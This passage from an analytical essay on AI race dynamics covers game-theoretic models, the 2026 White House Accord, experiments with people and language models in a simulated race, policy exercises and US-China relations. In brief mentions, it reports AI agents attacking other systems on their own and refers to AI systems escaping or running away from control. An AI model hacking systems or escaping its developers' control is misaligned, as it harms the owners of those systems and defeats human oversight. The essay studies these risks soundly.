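If one of the three racing companies slows to the speed the common rule would set, the others reduce their capability research only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is about a quarter of the reduction the rule would bring if it bound all three.

Most of the danger remains because the restrained company controls only a third of it. If its rivals had not reacted, the chance of catastrophe would still have been about 61%. Their reaction depends on how the prize compares with the value each company keeps if it loses. With three companies, rivals respond to slight restraint by slowing down a little if the prize is more than three times that value, and by speeding up if it is less. Gan is therefore less hopeful than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who expect rivals to slow down when a firm convincingly commits to caution.

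Gan also concludes that a voluntary pledge by all three companies would collapse, since each would gain by speeding up again. But the companies in his model choose one speed for the whole takeoff, so they cannot respond when a rival breaks the pledge. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can sustain pacing without a binding rule because they can respond to rivals.

### Why full openness slows the race

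Another remedy in Gan's model, besides a binding limit on speed, is for every company to publish its capability findings immediately. The companies would then advance together, so research would no longer improve any one company's chance of winning the prize.

Openness also removes partial responsibility. In the ordinary race, a company gets the full benefit of arriving sooner but counts only a third of the danger. When companies share their findings, each company's work contributes a third of everyone's progress and a third of the danger. Each company therefore gives progress and danger the same relative weight as under a common rule, and average spending on capability research falls to the same 0.06%.

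Companies would have to publish all their research immediately. A company that waited six months would have a six-month head start, and any research kept private would restore some of the reward for speed. Foreign competitors could also use the findings, a problem that Gan leaves out. No company has a reason to be the first to give up its lead, so openness might need enforcing as much as a speed limit would.

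### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the text, which commits each company to four layers of controls:

1. Internal controls track what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, particularly where cyberattacks or biological and chemical dangers are concerned. They must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways."
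2. An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the controls and receives the auditors' reports.

The companies will also meet to set standards and best practices. According to the text, it may make sense to turn the four steps into law over time. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that the steps have no legal weight for now, although Trump called the accord "morally binding". The accord sets up no common auditor and no single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’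 accord*.

The accord does not limit how fast the companies may develop AI. Gan therefore expects them to race as fast as before, because each still gains as much by speeding up and still bears only part of the danger. Making the four layers compulsory would not change this.

Audits might lead companies to put more effort into safety. If all three spent 25% of their computing power on safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe in a race would fall from 75% to 54%. The companies would offset part of the gain by raising capability research from 50% to 75%, because safer systems make speed less dangerous. If audits instead made safety research 25% more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 66%, compared with 63% if the companies did not speed up in response.

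### The case for audits

Even so, a fall from 75% to 54% is slightly larger than one company would achieve by almost stopping its own capability research. Audits also require less sacrifice, since a company does not have to let its rivals pass it. But the accord does not set a level of safety spending, so this figure shows what audits might achieve if they led to a fivefold increase in that spending.

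Gan's model also leaves out monitoring itself. Before anyone is harmed, an auditor might discover that a company has misjudged its system's abilities or that a control has failed. Such mistakes can happen at any speed of development. Eastland reports that several signatories, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had already committed to independent evaluators. The accord may therefore have the most effect on companies that had not, and it makes outside evaluation acceptable to an administration that had distrusted the groups best suited to do it.

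Polborn's model suggests that if the companies used their meetings on standards to agree on minimum restrictions, and auditors could confirm that everyone kept to them, no company would have to loosen its own to match a less careful rival. The accord does not yet provide this, because an auditor checks whether a company's controls work as intended, and weak controls can pass that test. It also does not require companies to publish the results, so a rival may learn little from them.

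Auditors could also help enforce a later limit on speed by measuring how much computing power each company uses for capability research. Companies that agreed on such a limit among themselves might face antitrust objections. Gan thinks regulators can distinguish an agreement on a common pace of research from one on prices or output, but he does not claim that an exemption from antitrust law would be harmless.

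## How people, AI models, companies and governments behaved, 2025 and 2026

Race models predict what players will do if they understand their payoffs and calculate correctly, but real people may do neither. In 2025 and 2026, researchers put people, language models and policy experts into simulated AI races, while companies and governments had to decide whether to slow down in the real race.

### People racing for a small prize

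In the July 2026 experiment *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, people recruited online played in pairs, each running a company in a technology race adapted from Han's model. Of 471 recruits, 340 completed the experiment. In every round, both players chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more. The race ended after a random number of rounds, nine on average. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

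Unsafe choices put only the winner's earnings at risk. A winner who had been unsafe in every round had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the group, and one who had been unsafe in half the rounds had half that chance.

Suppose each player had to make the same choice in every round. The rules imply the following expected points for a nine-round race.

| Full risk | Both safe | Unsafe against safe | Both unsafe | Safe against unsafe |
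|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 |
| **60%** | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 |
| **90%** | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 |

At 10%, unsafe development is the dominant strategy. At 60% and 90%, the game is a trust dilemma. A player in the 60% group should develop safely if they think their rival is at least 68% likely to do so. In the 90% group, a 3% likelihood is enough, so those players should have been much more careful than the 60% group.

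After the first round, players in both groups chose unsafe development 56% of the time. The experimenters had planned this comparison in advance and expected a difference.

One likely reason the groups behaved alike is that players could change their choice each round. Against a rival who is always safe, a single unsafe choice wins a nine-round race by half a step. That is worth about 109 points when the full risk is 10%, 103 when it is 60% and 99 when it is 90%, compared with 59 for always staying safe. The reward for finishing slightly ahead was therefore almost the same in every group.

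Players in the 10% group were unsafe more often, 64% of the time. But the experimenters added this group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% and 43% in the other two groups. Once the analysis accounts for nationality and other characteristics, the difference is no longer statistically significant.

### The rival's last move

The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the rival's previous choice. A player's odds of choosing unsafely were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so, enough to raise a 50% chance to 70%. The link was weaker, and just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057), in another analysis that allowed for pairs differing in their average tendency to take risks. Part of the link may therefore come from pairs in which both players were inclined to be unsafe from the start.

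The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe choices is weaker than the experiment's title suggests. When both players had been safe in the previous round, being one step behind raised a 50% chance of an unsafe choice to about 57%. This result was barely significant when the analysis included the player's first-round choice (p = 0.048) and not significant without it (p = 0.113). For players who had just been unsafe against a safe rival, the estimated effect was the opposite, with those further ahead more likely to be unsafe again.

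Players who were behind also had a reason other than fear to be unsafe. Only winners could lose their earnings, so a player with little hope of catching up could collect the higher pay for unsafe development at almost no risk. At 90%, a player even does better by losing on purpose to a rival who is always unsafe. If he is safe once and unsafe afterwards, he finishes half a step behind and keeps 16.6 points, whereas matching the rival throughout would be worth 6.8. Unlike these players, a real company that cuts corners can suffer an accident even when it is behind.

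Players' attitudes to risk barely predicted how often they acted unsafely. Before the race, each player had chosen one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed payment to a large but uncertain one. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) reanalysed the data and found a correlation of -0.015 between this choice and the frequency of unsafe behaviour.

The experimenters also built a model in which players copy strategies that earn more. With its standard settings, the model predicts unsafe choices 99% of the time at 10%, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%. People behaved very differently. To fit the data, the experimenters had to make copying much less responsive to earnings. In the fitted model, a player adopts a strategy worth 50 more points 62% of the time, compared with almost always under the standard settings.

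The finding about rivals is the most relevant to real developers, because it suggests that one careless competitor can make others careless even when they have no taste for risk. But it came from analyses that the experimenters ran after their planned tests had failed, so it needs to be replicated. The stakes were also tiny, and a setback hurt only the player who suffered it. The experiment therefore can't show whether fear of a shared catastrophe would restrain people.

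### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues, who include both of the original experimenters, had each of seven language models play the race against copies of itself. Several were small, cheap versions of their makers' systems. The next table shows how often each model acted unsafely in the first five rounds.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| **GPT-5-nano (OpenAI)** | 17% |
| **Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic)** | 22% |
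| **Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic)** | 33% |
| **GPT-5.4-nano (OpenAI)** | 54% |
| **People** | 56% |
| **Three Gemini models (Google)** | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average but played differently. In a statistical model that predicted each move, the rival's previous move carried 48% of the predictive weight for people and only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. People also varied much more than the models did. Pham and colleagues sorted the games into eleven common patterns of play, and the human games covered all eleven. Three patterns covered 95% of GPT-5-nano's games, and two covered all of Claude Opus 5's.

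The models also responded differently to the level of risk. Claude Opus 5 was unsafe almost every time when the full risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. That is the best policy for a player who must stick to one choice and trusts its rival to do the same, and a model playing a copy of itself has unusually good reason for that trust. The Gemini models were unsafe less often as the risk rose, but still more than half the time. GPT-5-nano was unsafe about 12% to 15% of the time at every level.

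It is unclear whether any of this reflects an understanding of the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail only for a different, much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and expected payoffs only 17% of the time. Its choices sometimes changed when the researchers reworded the description of the game or replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with neutral letters.

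Instructions had an even larger effect. Telling a model in its prompt that it was running a company with a strong appetite for risk, rather than a very cautious one, raised its share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points.

GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16% of the time in races with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe between 84% and 87% of the time across the same group sizes. These figures don't show whether having fewer AI companies would be safer, because adding players also changed the payoffs, and each combination of model, risk level and group size had only ten races.

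The results are weak evidence of how executives at AI companies would behave. They are more relevant to organisations that rely on AI agents to make competitive decisions or advise on them, because the wording of a prompt may determine how much danger the agents accept.

### Exercises with policy experts

Other researchers have used methods that are more realistic than experiments but less controlled. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a board game in which teams play companies and governments in an AI race. The game's developers say that the companies usually end up racing, and that they often stress safety to governments while giving it low priority internally. Governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying its AI, as the models of preventive war predict.

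RAND runs two-hour exercises in which participants advise the US president during a crisis over AGI. Rich Girven, who works on them, reports 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of play summed across participants, which implies about 13 people per run. The participants included policymakers, researchers and people from industry.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants first learned that China had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. They then learned that a leading American company claimed to have already reached it and wanted government support.

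Participants who thought the first to have AGI would gain a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive action, even though it might destabilise relations with China. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or hold back China's. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

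These recommendations fit the RAND model of Abraham and colleagues. In that model, a first-mover advantage raises the stake, and so the gain from racing, while a greater fear of disaster raises the shared loss. But participants gave their beliefs and their advice in the same discussion, so the exercises don't show that the beliefs caused the advice. Somebody who already favoured confrontation might have argued for a first-mover advantage to justify it.

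Participants also knew that China was racing, which real governments have to work out for themselves. In a trust dilemma played once, knowing that the rival is racing is reason enough to race. Participants who still wanted an understanding with China must have thought that it could change course, or that a race was too dangerous even if China stayed in it. Girven says the purpose of the exercises is preparedness rather than prediction. They can show which disagreements are likely to matter in a crisis, but not how often a real government would choose each option.

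### Three reasons a company might slow down

Companies and governments don't reveal their payoffs, so an observer has to infer them from their decisions. The same decision can fit several games.

In one prisoner's dilemma between two companies, racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 1 and restraint alone 0. If racing by either or both also brings each company an expected loss of 2, the game becomes a trust dilemma, in which racing alone is worth 2, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing -1 and restraint alone -2.

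If the loss falls only on the company that races, holding back while a rival races is still worth 0. Restraint is then dominant, because it pays more whether the rival holds back (3 against 2) or races (0 against -1). Such losses include lawsuits, lost customers and the theft or escape of the company's own systems. A company worried about them will slow down whatever its rivals do, so it doesn't need to trust its rivals.

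The next table sets out what each explanation would have predicted for the main events of 2026.

| Event | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma | Private costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic makes pausing depend on its lead** | A promise to pause alone does not last | The promise weakens if rivals seem unlikely to match it | The promise weakens if pausing would lose more business than it protects |
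| **OpenAI and Anthropic pause some work** | No pause unless a rule or the threat of retaliation compels it | Each pauses if it expects the other to | Each pauses after its own failures, whatever the other does |
| **Anthropic's chief executive calls for slower development** | Rivals welcome the call and keep racing | Rivals slow down if they believe the offer | Rivals slow down only where speed threatens their own business |
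| **Trump refuses to slow down** | He refuses whatever China does | He refuses while he doubts that China would slow down | He refuses if he expects to bear little of the harm |
| **The United States and China agree to talk** | Talks produce no restraint | Talks build confidence and may lead to restraint | Talks cover accidents that each country fears for its own sake |

### Company policies and pauses

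In February 2026 Anthropic changed its safety policy so that any pause in development would depend on how far ahead it was, which the publication Transformer covered in *The end of voluntary pauses*. All three explanations predict that an unconditional promise to pause would be hard to keep, but they differ on what would restore it. In a prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic would need a binding rule. In a trust dilemma, a believable promise from its rivals might be enough. With private costs, a larger penalty for accidents would be enough. None of these changes has yet happened in isolation, so the policy does not show which one would work.

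A prisoner's dilemma played once cannot explain a policy of pausing only with a lead, because in that game a company would not pause however far ahead it was. Such a policy makes more sense in a race like the one Armstrong and colleagues modelled, where a leader uses its lead to take precautions. If Anthropic is never clearly ahead, however, its policy may never require a pause.

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work between July and September 2026. These pauses are evidence that competition does not make every pause impossible, but a short pause may do a company little harm. In Gan's model, one of three racing companies loses 2.75% of its expected payoff if it delays by a month. It would accept that if the delay prevented a larger loss of its own.

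Private costs were plausible by then. The columnist Andreas Kluth wrote in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* that AI agents had already attacked other systems on their own. A company whose agents break into someone else's computers faces legal claims and angry customers, even if no rival gains or loses by it.

Two companies that pause in the same few months may be responding to each other, or each may have found problems in its own systems. How the pauses end would be better evidence than when they begin. If each company resumes when it has repaired its own controls, it probably paused because of its own problems. If one resumes as soon as the other does, the pause probably depended on trust or on the threat of retaliation, as in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium. This test could still mislead, because companies often use similar methods and might solve the same problem at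 about the same time.

### Amodei's call to pace the frontier

Amodei called for slower AI development in a September 2026 essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He argued that companies in democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, because those projects could pull ahead if the companies slowed by more. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes and criticises this argument.

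In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader's safety level is at most its lead divided by enmity, so the leader can give up exactly its lead when enmity is 1, which matches Amodei's limit, and twice its lead when enmity is 0.5. Amodei's limit therefore fits a rival that would abandon every precaution to win. The limit would also loosen if China agreed to slow down and others could check that it had.

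If American companies were six months ahead and used all six months for safety work, they would then be level with their rivals and, by Amodei's rule, could not slow down again. If the most dangerous systems came after that, the companies would have used their lead too early.

Amodei gave two reasons to fear a Chinese lead. He expected Chinese projects to run risks that American companies were avoiding, and he thought that even if China escaped those risks, it could use AI to dominate democracies militarily. The first reason matches what Tan calls the saviour premium, the extra incentive to deploy first when a developer believes its rival's system would be more dangerous. The second makes losing worse. Both can make a developer hurry, even one that wants to slow down.

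Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. One country might have the model that scores best on a mathematics test while another has more robots, factories and trained engineers. The importance of a lead depends on whether one side can do something specific that the other cannot counter, such as disabling the other's weapons through cyberattacks, and on how long that advantage lasts. The objection is fair, because Amodei's limit is hard to apply if nobody can measure the lead.

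Bauschard also points out that Amodei treats AI in one part of the essay as something that might escape human control, but as a tool that states control when discussing China. Like Katzke and Futerman, Bauschard fears that a large American lead could provoke a conflict. He cites a March 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it thought American companies were close to AGI.

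Rival companies' replies to Amodei are weak evidence of their payoffs. A company in a prisoner's dilemma benefits when others slow down, so it has reason to praise the idea of a slowdown. A company in a trust dilemma would praise it sincerely, and one worried about its reputation would praise it to look responsible.

Letting in outside evaluators is some evidence that a company does not plan to race in secret, because a company with such a plan would have more to lose from outside scrutiny. Anthropic and OpenAI had both committed to independent evaluators before they signed the White House Accord. Those commitments make it somewhat easier for each company to believe the other's claims about safety, but evaluators also help a company avoid embarrassing failures of its own. The commitments are therefore about equally consistent with a trust dilemma and with private costs.

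### Washington and Beijing

President Trump has shown no interest in slowing AI development. Kluth quotes him as saying "Whoever wins AI wins," and thinks Trump sees no reason to ease off because he believes the United States is narrowly ahead. Kluth thinks China is slightly behind and cannot ease off without losing.

Trump's refusal fits a prisoner's dilemma, in which he would keep racing even if China stopped. It also fits a trust dilemma, in which he would stop if China did but doubts that it would. He may also see no serious danger, since he has called warnings about AI a conspiracy. If he expects no shared disaster and thinks America will win, he may prefer a race to mutual restraint, in which case he faces no dilemma. Only his response to a verifiable Chinese offer to slow down could distinguish these explanations, and China has not publicly made one.

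Kluth describes the contest as a prisoner's dilemma and as Chicken, and suggests that the two countries could start playing a stag hunt instead. They could do so only if their payoffs changed, for example because both governments came to believe that winning would be less valuable or a race more dangerous.

The AI talks that the two governments announced in September are compatible with any of these games. Talking requires little of a government, so even one determined to race might agree to it. The channel for reporting AI incidents also serves each country's own interests, because each wants to know whether an attack on its computers came from a hostile government or a runaway system.

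Baliga and Sjöström showed that talk can prevent an arms race when both sides are probably in a trust dilemma, but not when both are known to prefer racing. The next exchange is due by November 2026. An offer to let the other side inspect something would reveal more than another statement of concern, as it does when companies let in outside evaluators. A refusal would reveal less than an offer, since honest governments also turn down inspections that expose their defences.

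### Is China racing for AGI?

China's aims are crucial to what the United States should do in a trust dilemma, but would make no difference in a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, list four assumptions behind the case for an American race, one of which is that another country is racing or soon will be. They say a country races if its main aim in AI development is to reach AGI before others, and they doubted in 2025 that such a race was under way.

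In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, a 2025 article in The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh also argued that the race was largely one-sided. He studies AI risk and governance at the University of Cambridge. He said China's strategy prioritises long-term development goals, while American companies pursue superintelligence. He described the Trump administration as also fairly sceptical about AGI and more concerned with keeping American AI dominant around the world, although the administration still spoke of a race that one side must lose.

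If that is right, the two governments may mostly be competing for markets and industrial strength. Such a contest has no finish line, and the country that falls behind can recover. American companies could still be racing each other to AGI.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies promoted the idea of a race with China through newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. In an essay against safety regulation, for example, the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI. Companies that benefit from light regulation have a reason to exaggerate this danger. But the article draws largely on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so it is not an independent check on his view of China.

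How much his evidence should change American policy depends on how bad defeat would be. Suppose an American official thinks China is equally likely to be racing or not, then sees Chinese policy concentrate on factories and hospitals, which the official judges twice as likely if China is not racing. The official's confidence that China is not racing should rise from 50% to about 67%. That is enough to justify restraint in the RAND example where each country needs to be 53% sure. But if fear of permanent subjugation raises the requirement to 90%, the official would need evidence that is nine times as likely if China is not racing as if it is.

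China's government might also avoid talking about AGI because it lacks the chips to compete openly, or because it wants to keep a programme secret. Its aims could also have changed since 2025. Even if Chinese companies build more capable models only to sell them, they would narrow the American lead, and American developers may respond in the same way whatever Beijing intends. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that racing makes a rival more likely to race. If China starts a crash programme, it will be hard to tell whether it had always planned one or was responding to an American one.
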